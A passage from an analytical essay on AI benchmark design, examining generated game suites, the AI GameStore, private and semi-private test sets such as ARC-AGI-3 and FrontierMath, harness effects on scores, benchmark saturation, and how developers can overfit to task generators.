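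Each language model played every game 30 times. At each turn it received the rules, the current position and a list of legal moves. Ordinary models won between 7.4% (Llama-3.3-70B) and 9.5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) of the time. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, won much more often, with OpenAI's o3-mini at 31.1%, DeepSeek-R1 at 32.5% and o1 at 36.3%. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

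The margin of error for o1 is about 6 points. If its 3,780 matches were independent, the margin would be about 1.5 points. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from differences between games, so a more precise score requires more games, which the generator can supply.

Those games would still come from a rather odd distribution, which depends on what strategy games o1 tends to invent and which of them pass the filters. Games about numbers made up 20.3% of the original 1,000 games but 36.7% of the final set, while combat games fell from 31.1% to 9.4%. Verma and colleagues suggest that number games are easier to program correctly and that winning conditions in combat games are harder to describe. The final mix therefore depends partly on what o1 could program, which has little to do with how well a game tests general ability.

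The choice of model to write the games matters even more. When Verma and colleagues ran the same process with GPT-4o, only 10 of 1,000 games survived, and 8 of these were near-copies of tic-tac-toe. They take the contrast with o1 as evidence that better models will write better games. That seems likely, but the contrast also means that a score on "generated games" has little meaning unless the generator is named. A model may also have an advantage on games it wrote itself. o1, which wrote the games, scored highest, although its lead over DeepSeek-R1 is well within the margin of error.

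A game with new rules can still pose a familiar problem. In one of the published examples, *Isolation*, players take turns to claim squares on a line of 13, and nobody may claim a square next to one already taken. A player wins by leaving the other without a move. Whoever starts can always win by taking the middle square and then mirroring every move. This is an old trick from mathematical puzzles, and a model that had read about it would not need to discover it. Verma and colleagues checked for copied code and found only moderate similarity between the games' programs, but they compared the games with one another, which can't show how much they resemble older games.

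They also played 10 of the 126 games themselves and found that all 10 programs followed their rules. This is reassuring but doesn't rule out many faulty games. If a quarter of the games were faulty, a random sample of 10 would contain no faulty ones about 6% of the time.

### Games that people made for one another

Testers can start with games that people already play instead of relying on a model to invent them. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) argue that the right task space for measuring human-like general intelligence is "all conceivable human games", meaning every game that people could design and other people could enjoy, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread it. They contrast this with universal distributions like Legg and Hutter's, which give most of their weight to games that nobody would build or want to play.

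They argue that play helps people and other animals learn, and that games are often small versions of real activities, such as planning a campaign, negotiating or finding a way through unfamiliar terrain. Since people have invented games for nearly every skill they value, a system that could quickly learn any human game would need nearly all those skills.

The case for using games to test general intelligence is more convincing for the whole space of games than for any sample from it. Deep Blue showed that success at a single game is weak evidence of general ability, so the breadth of the sample matters a great deal. Games also have to be enjoyable, so designers tend to leave out the slow or tedious parts of valuable work. For example, a game about running a hospital is unlikely to involve much paperwork.

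The AI GameStore is a first attempt to sample this space. Ying and colleagues began with the 100 most popular games in each of five categories of Apple's App Store in 15 countries, along with 500 independent games from the online games shop Steam. They count 7,500 App Store games, but that is the number of chart places, and many games presumably appear in several countries' charts. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each game could work as a simple web program that takes a few minutes to play, gives a numerical score and requires little specialist knowledge. This left 100 games.

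Copyright and technical differences made it impractical to use the original games, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each from a description. Automatic tests checked for bugs, and then a researcher played the game and asked the model for corrections, usually four or five times. The process took about half an hour per game. To check the results, 25 people played adapted games and watched clips of the originals and of unrelated games. They rated the similarity of the adapted games' mechanics to those of the originals at 85.6 out of 100, and to those of the unrelated games at 16.8.

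The human standard comes from 106 people recruited online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game, so each game had about 11 players. The seven language models, all from 2025, could not react in real time, so Ying and colleagues built a harness (the software around a model that supplies prompts, tools or memory during a test). The harness paused the game every second, showed the model recent screenshots and its own notes, and prompted it for its actions over the next second. Each model played every game three times.

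Ying and colleagues set the median human score on each game to 100 and combined each model's scores across games with a geometric mean. GPT-5.2 scored 8.3, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7.5 and Qwen-3-VL-32B scored 4.7. The models also took at least 12 times as long as people. They made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and reached 10–30% of the human level on most of the others, but they beat the median person on a few easy games.

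The headline figure depends heavily on how the researchers treated failures. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero would make the whole result zero. To prevent this, they raised every score below 1 to 1. Suppose a model scores zero on 35 of 100 games and 30 on each of the other 65. Its geometric mean is then

1^0.35 × 30^0.65 ≈ 9.1.

The same results would give a score of 4.1 if the minimum were 0.1 instead of 1, and 19.5 with an ordinary average. The model is far below people on all three figures, but "less than 10% of the human score" depends partly on the formula.

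Ying and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on ten of the games with Claude Code, a more elaborate harness. It scored 12.5, compared with 5.9 for Claude Opus 4.5 with the standard harness. They attribute the difference to the harness, but the models also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

They conclude that models have particular trouble with memory, planning and working out hidden rules. The sample gives only limited support for this. Three researchers rated how much each game relies on each of seven abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5, and the average rating for memory was 0.2. Fifty-six games depend mainly on timing or vision, four on planning, three on discovering rules, one on social reasoning and none on memory. Every game uses only a keyboard and lasts two minutes.

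The AI GameStore therefore samples from a much narrower set than all conceivable human games: popular, well-reviewed games that work in short sessions, that Gemini classified as suitable and that Claude could program. Ying and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They found that the 100 games resemble titles from 29 of the 31 large genres in a catalogue of about 345,000 titles, but that narrative, simulation, real-time strategy and quiz games are under-represented. Matching people on this set would show that a model can learn casual games quickly. That would be a real achievement, but it would not be evidence of how well the model could play a strategy game that takes a week.

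Using popular games also makes it more likely that they appeared in models' training data. The adapted games include versions of Angry Birds and Water Sort, a puzzle about pouring coloured liquids between tubes, and the web contains plenty of advice on both. Ying and colleagues point out that the layouts and levels are new, but accept that knowledge of related games may still have helped the models. Any such help has been modest so far. GPT-5.2, for example, often fired horizontally or away from the targets in the Angry Birds adaptation. Familiarity can't explain such low scores, but it will become a more serious concern as scores rise.

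People have the same advantage, probably to a greater degree. Many of the human players must have spent hours on matching puzzles and platform games before the experiment, so giving people and models equal time with the adapted version doesn't make their experience equal. The gap between them partly reflects that earlier practice.

Testers can make games less familiar by changing the rules. Two students invented variants of 30 of the games, including one in which a cat that used to patrol a single platform can chase the player's mouse anywhere. Ying and colleagues did not use these variants in the evaluation. Testers can also have people design original games for the test, as with ARC-AGI-3, an interactive benchmark from 2026. Either way, the games stay new only until developers can practise on them. Ying and colleagues have published only 10 of their 100 games, although they offer access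 to the full set on request. They consider the public games representative, but those games require more than twice as much planning on average as the whole set, so practising on them would prepare a system for a somewhat different test.

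## Keeping tasks unseen by models and their developers

A handwritten test can resist gaming even with only a hundred tasks, as long as the tester controls who sees them. It can include task families that developers have never seen, which a known generator can't produce. But people have to write a replacement for every task that leaks, so repairing a leak takes much more work than it would with a generator.

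Hidden tests also tend to be small, which makes their scores imprecise. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive benchmark that followed the ARC-AGI grid puzzles in March 2026, has 55 hidden environments for testing the leading models. If a system averages 50% on them, the standard error of that score as an estimate of its performance on similar environments can be as high as √(0.5 × 0.5/55), or 6.7 percentage points.

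### Private, semi-private and time-stamped tests

The most secure option is a *private test set*, which neither the public nor the developers ever receive. Developers submit their code, and the tester runs it on a closed computer. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, ran its 2025 contest this way. Entries had no internet access during the final test, so they couldn't send the puzzles to anyone.

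The contest used two hidden sets. Public standings during the contest showed scores on one set, but the final ranking depended on the other. A team that kept the version with the best public score therefore gained nothing from any luck in that score. Contestants also had to share their solutions before they saw their final scores.

This arrangement excludes the leading commercial models, because they run only on their developers' servers. ARC Prize tests them with a *semi-private test set* of unpublished tasks, which it sends to those servers during the test. It requires every company it tests to agree not to retain the data, but it has no direct way to check what happens on the company's servers, so the protection depends partly on trusting the company to comply.

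Testers can also use public tasks written after a model's training ended. LiveBench takes questions from recent sources such as maths competitions, research papers and news articles, and its makers regularly replace old questions. MathArena tests models on maths competition problems soon after the organisers publish them. A model released before a competition and not updated since can't have trained on that competition's problems, so testers don't have to rely on the developer's account of its training data. Anyone can also inspect the questions afterwards.

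This protection expires quickly, because next year's models may train on this year's problems. Competitions also vary in difficulty from year to year, so comparing models fairly requires running them all on the same new problems. The problems are also usually new examples of familiar types. A school maths competition covers much the same topics every year, so succeeding on the latest one is more like solving a new maze than a new kind of puzzle.

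### The hidden sets of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest version of the benchmark, reports that 913 teams entered the first contest in 2020. The winner solved about 20% of the private set with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. The paper gives 53.5% as the top score in the 2024 contest.

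ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* lists 1,000 public training tasks, plus public, semi-private and private sets of 120 tasks each. ARC Prize calibrated the three smaller sets to make their scores comparable, which allows the same check for leaks as comparing results on public and secret seeds.

The winning score on the private set was 24% in 2025. The next winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that the foundation announced in December.

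Making the public and hidden tasks similar also helps developers prepare. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that a developer can generate so many puzzles like the public ones, and train a model on them, that the model hardly has to adapt to solve the hidden ones. The foundation believes this happened with both older benchmarks, by accident or on purpose.

Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC-AGI files store colours as numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. Yet the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, as the benchmark does. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC-AGI material, but much weaker evidence that training on similar puzzles had raised its score, because a model could learn the code from public ARC-AGI software in ordinary web data.

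### How ARC-AGI-3 separates its public and private environments

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. The environments contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects such as keys and flowers.

The benchmark has three sets:

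- 25 public environments, which demonstrate the format
- 55 semi-private environments, for testing models on their developers' servers
- 55 fully private environments, for the contest

The 110 private environments are harder than the public ones and deliberately out-of-distribution, with a wider range of game mechanics and little overlap with the public set. A developer who trains on close copies of the 25 public games should therefore gain less than one who trained on copies of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

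The designers also wanted every environment to differ from existing video games and from the others in the benchmark. They looked for pairs of environments that a single program could solve, and considered a pair too similar if that program was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

This check catches only near-duplicates. Suppose each of two environments needs a solution of at least 400 lines. The pair fails only if a single 400-line program solves both, in which case the second environment adds nothing. A pair with a shared solution of 500 lines would pass, even though that would imply the environments share about three quarters of their logic.

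The games were indeed unfamiliar to early models. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's analysis of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models repeatedly mistook the environments for games such as Tetris, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated one environment as a game like Breakout and wasted its actions on that theory.

When the private set is made harder, a gap between public and private scores no longer shows that a model was trained on the public tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public environments and about 1.5% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to difficulty. That is plausible, but the same gap could appear if the model had also trained on the public environments.

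ARC Prize leaves scores on public environments off its official leaderboard. To show how little these scores mean, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public environments by replaying moves people had made.

### The harness experiment

A harness can also contain knowledge of a test. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses aimed at three public environments (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers could not see while building them.

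The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports two results for Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness from a team at Duke University:

| Environment | No harness | Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of TR87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| BP35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The foundation concludes that the performance of specially built harnesses on environments their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones. These two results don't establish this, because TR87 is not one of the three environments the researchers targeted. If they had not seen it, the 97.1% is an example of successful transfer. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* calls TR87 a known environment, but the paper doesn't support that description. The paper also doesn't explain how the variant differed from the published version of TR87, so the researchers may have seen something similar.

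The paper doesn't give the average gains on the three targets and the other 22 environments, which a convincing comparison would include. It does report that results across the two sets were extremely "bimodal", clustering at high and low values, and that the Duke harness solved all three targets in about as many actions as people needed.

The contrast between TR87 and BP35 may also reflect differences between the games more than anyone's familiarity with them. ARC Prize describes TR87 as a game on which most models make some progress, in its discussion of Opus 4.8. BP35 may need an ability that Opus 4.6 lacked regardless of harness.

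The experiment better supports the foundation's other conclusion, that the models could perceive the grids and use the controls. Opus 4.6 could not have scored 97.1% on an environment without doing both. The result also shows that a harness can account for nearly all of a score, so a leaderboard that allowed any harness would partly measure the skill of the harness builders.

### Scores from March to November 2026

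A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on efficiency as well as success. If the human standard for a level is *h* actions and an AI system completes it in *a* actions, the system scores (h/a)² for that level, with a cap on how much it can gain by beating the human standard. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human standard therefore scores 1% for that level. Later levels count for more. In an environment with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so a system that completed only the first level of every such environment, at human efficiency, would score 6.7%.

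The best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 0.37% in early reports, before the foundation revised its figures in April. The table shows some later results on the semi-private set, taken from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the standard scores from October and November, Faisal's report.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
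|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists results without naming the harness. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 is presumably an adapter score, since it is well above the model's 81.2% on the standard harness.

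With the *Standard harness*, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features the model's developer designed for managing long tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the earlier part of a long session. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the Standard harness at the highest setting.

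The two columns measure different things, and mixing them exaggerates progress. Some news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did this. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

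ARC Prize said in the spring that official scores would not use a harness. In July, OpenAI objected that the official setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and reported a score of 38.3% with its own settings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the settings tripled its scores, but 38.3% is nearly five times the official 7.8%. The 38.3% and 7.8% scores therefore probably come from different sets of environments, most likely because OpenAI could run only the public ones.

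Chollet accepted much of the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. This distinction is sensible, and ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score. But applying it requires knowing why a developer built a feature, and outsiders often can't tell.

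### Preparation for the format

If nothing leaked, a hidden test rules out memorised answers, but it doesn't show how a model became good at that kind of task. Suppose one company improves its model's reasoning in general, while another trains its model on thousands of homemade games that have coloured grids, a few keys and no instructions. Both models may do well on the 55 hidden environments, but only the first company's model is likely to have improved much on other unfamiliar work.

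ARC Prize recognises this problem and wants the official leaderboard to show systems that nobody has prepared for ARC-AGI-3, because success by such systems would be developer-aware generalisation. It can exclude a harness that contains strategies for the games, but it can't rule out training on similar games, because the leading developers don't disclose their full training data.

The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5, unlike its earlier models, after the benchmark's format had become public. Anthropic could therefore have trained the model specifically for that format, although nobody has shown that it did. ARC Prize instead attributed the model's record score to stronger logical reasoning.

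The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with one from Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as two other models, and its lead over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre.

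It may fit, but two games are a small sample, and the benchmarks also calculate scores differently. ARC-AGI-3 squares a system's efficiency, so a moderate improvement in ability can produce a large jump in the score. If a model goes from needing four times as many actions as people to needing twice as many, its score on a level rises from 6% to 25%. A benchmark that counted only completed levels would show no change.

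The ARC-AGI-3 contest offers clearer evidence that preparation works on hidden tasks. Contestants build their systems for this benchmark and can't use the leading commercial models. In the 2025 trial contest, the winning system scored 12.58% on three hidden games by learning to predict which actions would change the screen, which helped it explore. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 contest reached 72.56%. That score shows only that a team with months to prepare for the format can do well on environments it has never seen, though some of the methods behind it may prove useful elsewhere.

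Comparing results across benchmarks can help separate the two explanations. In ARC Prize's list, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three benchmarks. If the first two scores reflected a broad ability to handle unfamiliar problems, we would expect higher scores on the third. Part of the gap must come from ARC-AGI-3's new demands, such as exploration and efficiency, so it doesn't prove that anyone trained these models on grid puzzles. But it does show that a high score on hidden tasks in one format can be a poor guide to performance in another.

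The earliest scores may therefore be the most informative. In March 2026, developers had seen only a preview with a few games, so they had little chance to prepare, and their models scored below 1%. By September, they had known the full format for about five months. GPT-6 Astra's results are strong evidence that it can work out unfamiliar games of this type, and with the adapter it used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels. ARC Prize doesn't claim that this makes Astra a general intelligence, and it notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

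### The dispute over data retention

Secrecy also depends on the terms under which companies offer their models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's terms required the company to retain data from users' requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because the requirement would have applied to its hidden tasks. The foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

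A company can store requests without training on them, and may have good reasons to do so, such as investigating misuse. But stored tasks can leak later, or an employee can use them without realising what they are. ARC Prize would have found it hard to make an exception for one company without weakening its agreements with the others.

The two organisations seem to have resolved at least part of the dispute. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores for Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3, and for Fable 5.2 on all three, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The list doesn't give the terms of the tests. Before these scores appeared, strict secrecy had left the leaderboard without a verified score for one of the leading models.

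Agreements not to retain data also become harder to rely on as more companies take part. Between July and November 2026, ARC Prize listed scores on ARC-AGI-3 for 19 releases from eight developers. It may have run some of the open models on its own computers, but it must have sent the same 55 environments to several companies' servers many times. A failure at any one of those companies could compromise the set.

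People can leak hidden tasks too. Ten members of the public tried each candidate environment before it entered the benchmark, to confirm that people could solve it. These testers are unlikely to have remembered enough to help a developer, but a test that relies on human results can never be completely secret.

### Access and errors in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult maths problems from Epoch AI. The problems were kept secret from the public, but OpenAI, which had paid for the original set, had access to many of the problems and solutions. Most people learned this only around December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model on the benchmark. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. Epoch AI also arranged to withhold some of the solutions from OpenAI.

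There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But even without training on the questions and answers, a developer that has them can gain an advantage over competitors that don't, through adaptive overfitting or by learning which kinds of problem to prepare for. Before publishing any comparison, its maintainers should therefore disclose who paid for the benchmark and who has seen which tasks.

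FrontierMath also had many errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems and reduced the hardest tier from 50 problems to 43. Scores from before and after the correction are not directly comparable, because a wrong answer in the key penalises a model that solves the problem and may reward one that makes the same mistake as the problem's author.

Secrecy makes errors in a benchmark's tasks harder to find, because outsiders can't look for them and demonstrate them, and users have to rely on the benchmark's owner to check. Secrecy is probably not the main cause of the errors, since SWE-bench Verified was public and still had many faulty tests. The owner of a private benchmark can help catch more errors by paying independent experts to solve every task without seeing the answer, and by publishing old tasks once it has replacements.

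### Whether private benchmarks last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examines *saturation* in 60 text-based benchmarks. A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer reliably distinguish the best models, and nearly half of the 60 were. Private test sets had little effect on saturation, although one might expect them to keep benchmarks useful for longer if hiding tasks prevented inflated scores. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and expert-curated ones held up better. The researchers also compared 14 benchmarks built from templates with the 46 others, but they do not credit templates with slowing saturation.

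The result is weak evidence about private tests, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from about 50% to 25%, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of the four private benchmarks were saturated, which would make them look no better than the public ones.

The measure itself also depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, divide the difference by its standard error, and call the result R. The saturation index is then

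S = exp(−R²),

which is close to 1 when the models are hard to tell apart. When they calculate the standard error, they replace the number of questions, n, with √n, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate the results.

This means treating a benchmark with 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the index is 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With all 1,000 questions in the formula, the index would be 0.0005, which counts as very low. Akhtar and colleagues report that the two methods produce similar rankings (a correlation of 0.92) but put only 18.3% of the benchmarks in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that nearly half are saturated.

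Saturation is also different from gaming. A private benchmark can saturate because models have really learned to do its tasks, and secrecy should not prevent that. The index can even be high when every model fails. The same formula gives about 0.98 for the four scores in the ARC-AGI-3 paper's launch table, which range from 0.10% to 0.50% on 55 environments. Akhtar and colleagues accept that top models can cluster at low scores, and call this stagnation when they are not near the benchmark's ceiling.

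To measure whether secrecy reduces gaming, researchers would need to compare scores on public and private tasks of equal difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM8K and GSM1k. They would also need to repeat the comparison as new models appear. They can't rely on how long a benchmark takes to saturate, because that depends on real progress and the difficulty of the original tasks as well as on inflated scores.

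## How a randomly sampled test can still be gamed

Random sampling prevents developers from knowing which tasks a test will contain, but they can still train on thousands of tasks from the same generator or a good copy of it. A system trained this way may do very well on new draws and no better than before on other tasks, which is *generator overfitting*. It can happen as follows:

1. The developer obtains the generator, or writes an imitation of it from published examples.
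2. The generator or imitation produces a large number of tasks.
3. A model attempts the tasks and a program checks its answers. The developer keeps only the correct solutions.
4. The model trains on these solutions, often including the reasoning that led to them. The developer can then return to step 2 with harder tasks.
5. The tester picks a secret seed and runs the test. The numbers, layouts and wording are new, but the model has already practised on the same task families.

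In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation describes a version of this loop in which the model also invents the tasks. It works for any test whose answers a program can check, and it can produce millions of examples.

Developers can train on the same families of tasks that a test uses without intending to game it. They train on generated puzzles because the puzzles are easy to produce and the feedback is reliable. *TRON* (2026), which presents 520 generators of visual reasoning tasks for training, lists several similar collections of text puzzles. A test could easily include families that these collections already cover.

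Imitating a generator has also become easy. People wrote the ARC-AGI puzzles by hand, so there was no official generator to copy. RE-ARC already had generators for 391 of the 1,000 public training puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. For *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* (2026), a coding agent wrote generators for the other 609, and human reviewers found that only 19 puzzles needed manual correction.

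### Covering the task space

Suppose a generator chooses among K equally likely task families, and a developer draws n training tasks from it. The chance that a particular family never appears in training is

(1 − 1/K)^n ≈ e^(−n/K).

With 10,000 families, the chance that a given family is new to a model is about 37% after training on 10,000 draws and 0.005% after 100,000. In a test of 100 families, about 37 would be new to the model after 10,000 draws. After 100,000 draws, the chance that any would be new is only about 0.5%.

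Most generators produce some families more often than others. If family i has probability pᵢ, the chance that a randomly drawn test task belongs to an unseen family is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n.

Suppose a task generator takes 90% of its draws from 1,000 common families and the other 10% from 9,000 rare ones. The table compares this generator with one that makes all 10,000 families equally likely. In the last column, training tasks come from the skewed generator, but the tester gives every family the same chance of appearing in the test.

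| Training draws | Unseen, equal families | Unseen, skewed generator | Unseen, skewed training but even test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 37% | 9% | 81% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 3.3% | 30% |

When a generator produces some task families much more often than others, the developer benefits at first, because a small training set covers the families that appear most often in the test. But rare families may be missing from the training data even after many draws. Testers can exploit this by sampling rare families more often, though a developer with the generator's code can do the same in training.

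These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a model can see a family once without mastering it. They also assume that the developer's generator covers every family in the test. If the generator covers only 80% of them, at least 20% of the test will be new to the model however long it trains.

### Familiarity and inflated scores on ARC-AGI

ARC Prize believes that leading models overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in roughly this way, though it acknowledges in its report on the 2025 contest that it can't measure how much this helped. It also attributes some of reasoning models' progress to a real ability to adapt to new tasks.

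Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour code shows that it had learned the format, but not that this raised its score. To measure the effect, Google would have to train two models that differ only in whether they trained on ARC-style puzzles, and compare their results on hidden puzzles and on unrelated tasks.

Comparing public and private scores can't rule out generator overfitting either, because it would raise both scores, and even severe overfitting could leave no gap between them. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports an analysis by Poetiq, a company that builds puzzle-solving systems on top of other developers' models. Poetiq found that many models did much worse on ARC-AGI-1's semi-private puzzles than on its public evaluation puzzles, which suggests that the models had seen the public ones.

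In *NVARC solution to ARC-AGI-2 2025*, Sorokin and Puget describe a pipeline that made about 103,000 synthetic puzzles and a set of 3.2 million altered versions. Their team, NVARC, won the 2025 contest with a score of 24.03% on the private set. The contest's time limit ruled out long reasoning during the test, so according to NVIDIA, which employs both men, the team did the complex reasoning beforehand, while producing the training data. The final models only had to recognise patterns and adapt them. The system trained further on the examples in each hidden puzzle, so it did adapt to some extent.

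How well those 103,000 puzzles covered the hidden ones depends on how many kinds of ARC puzzle there are, which nobody knows. If there were 10,000 equally likely kinds, the puzzles would have covered almost all of them, but if there were a million, they would have missed about 90%.

NVARC's data is evidence of extensive preparation, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much the data contributed. The ARChitects, who came second with 16.53%, list synthetic data among the ideas that did not get them very far. Generating puzzles therefore doesn't guarantee a better score, though NVARC's data may still have helped, since the two systems differed in other ways.

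### A measured case of generator overfitting

Nguyen and Trinh (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*. They started with NVARC's released 4-billion-parameter model, which had already been trained mostly on synthetic puzzles, and compared several kinds of further training.

In one experiment, the model trained on 1,090 real puzzles and 36,000 puzzles that a generator had produced from 72 short programs. Its accuracy on new puzzles from the same 72 programs rose from 5.8% to 61.7%. On 30 real ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, it solved 8 of the 47 test grids, down from 9 before the training. Two versions of the model from this training scored 27.2% and 26.5% on the semi-private set, while the original model averaged 29.0%.

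Scores from repeated runs of the same system had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the small drop on the semi-private set could be chance. The 47 grids are also too few to rule out a modest improvement. But the 56-point gain on the generator's own puzzles did not appear in either test on real puzzles. A benchmark that drew fresh tasks from those 72 programs would have shown a tenfold improvement.

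A much larger generator did no better. Nguyen and Trinh built a second collection with 12,000 rules and nearly 96,000 puzzles, and trained another version on all of them together with real puzzles. It scored 28.6% on the semi-private set. This is partly because the generated puzzles differed from real ones in obvious ways. The output grid has the same shape as the input in about 70% of examples in the public evaluation set, but in only about 10% of examples in the generated puzzles. Puzzles more like the real ones might have helped more.

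Training on real public puzzles raised the average score on the hidden puzzles from 29.0% to 31.7%. None of the hidden puzzles had leaked, so the model seems to have learned something that helps with other puzzles of this kind. But it could not have become much better at anything else. Its vocabulary has only 16 symbols, including the ten colours and a few markers, so it can't read or write a sentence. The gain is evidence that the model got better at ARC puzzles, but almost no evidence about its general intelligence.

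### Training and testing with Reasoning Gym

Generators built for testing are often just as useful for training, and some projects offer them for both. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 100 generators for algebra, logic, graphs, games and other subjects, along with programs that check the answers. Users can adjust the difficulty.

The researchers first used the generators as a benchmark, on which OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and Llama 4 Maverick 41.5% at the harder settings. They then trained small models on the same library by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. They argue that unlimited instances remove concerns about memorisation. This is largely true of individual answers, but once a model has trained on the library, a high score on it no longer shows how the model handles unfamiliar task families.

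Stojanovski and colleagues also tested whether the training improves other abilities, using tasks at three levels of similarity to the training tasks. At the most similar level, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on some tasks in a category and tested it on another task from that category. Accuracy rose by 11.7 points in algebra, 7.4 in algorithms, 6.3 in arithmetic, 3.3 in games and 2.0 in cognition. The tests used only 50 problems, so the smaller gains could easily be due to chance.

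They then trained the model on one category and tested it on others. The table shows some of the results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Training category | Test category | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Games | ARC | 6.5 | 4.3 |

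Several of these gains are large, and they can't come from practice on the tested families. Some may come from learning how to present an answer. The training rewarded correct formatting, and Stojanovski and colleagues report that the models learned this early. The table counts only correct answers, but a checking program may mark a correct answer wrong if it is in the wrong format. This could explain part of the jump in geometry from almost zero, and part of the surprising improvement in algebra after training on games. The small drops on ARC suggest that what the model learned was not equally useful for all tasks.

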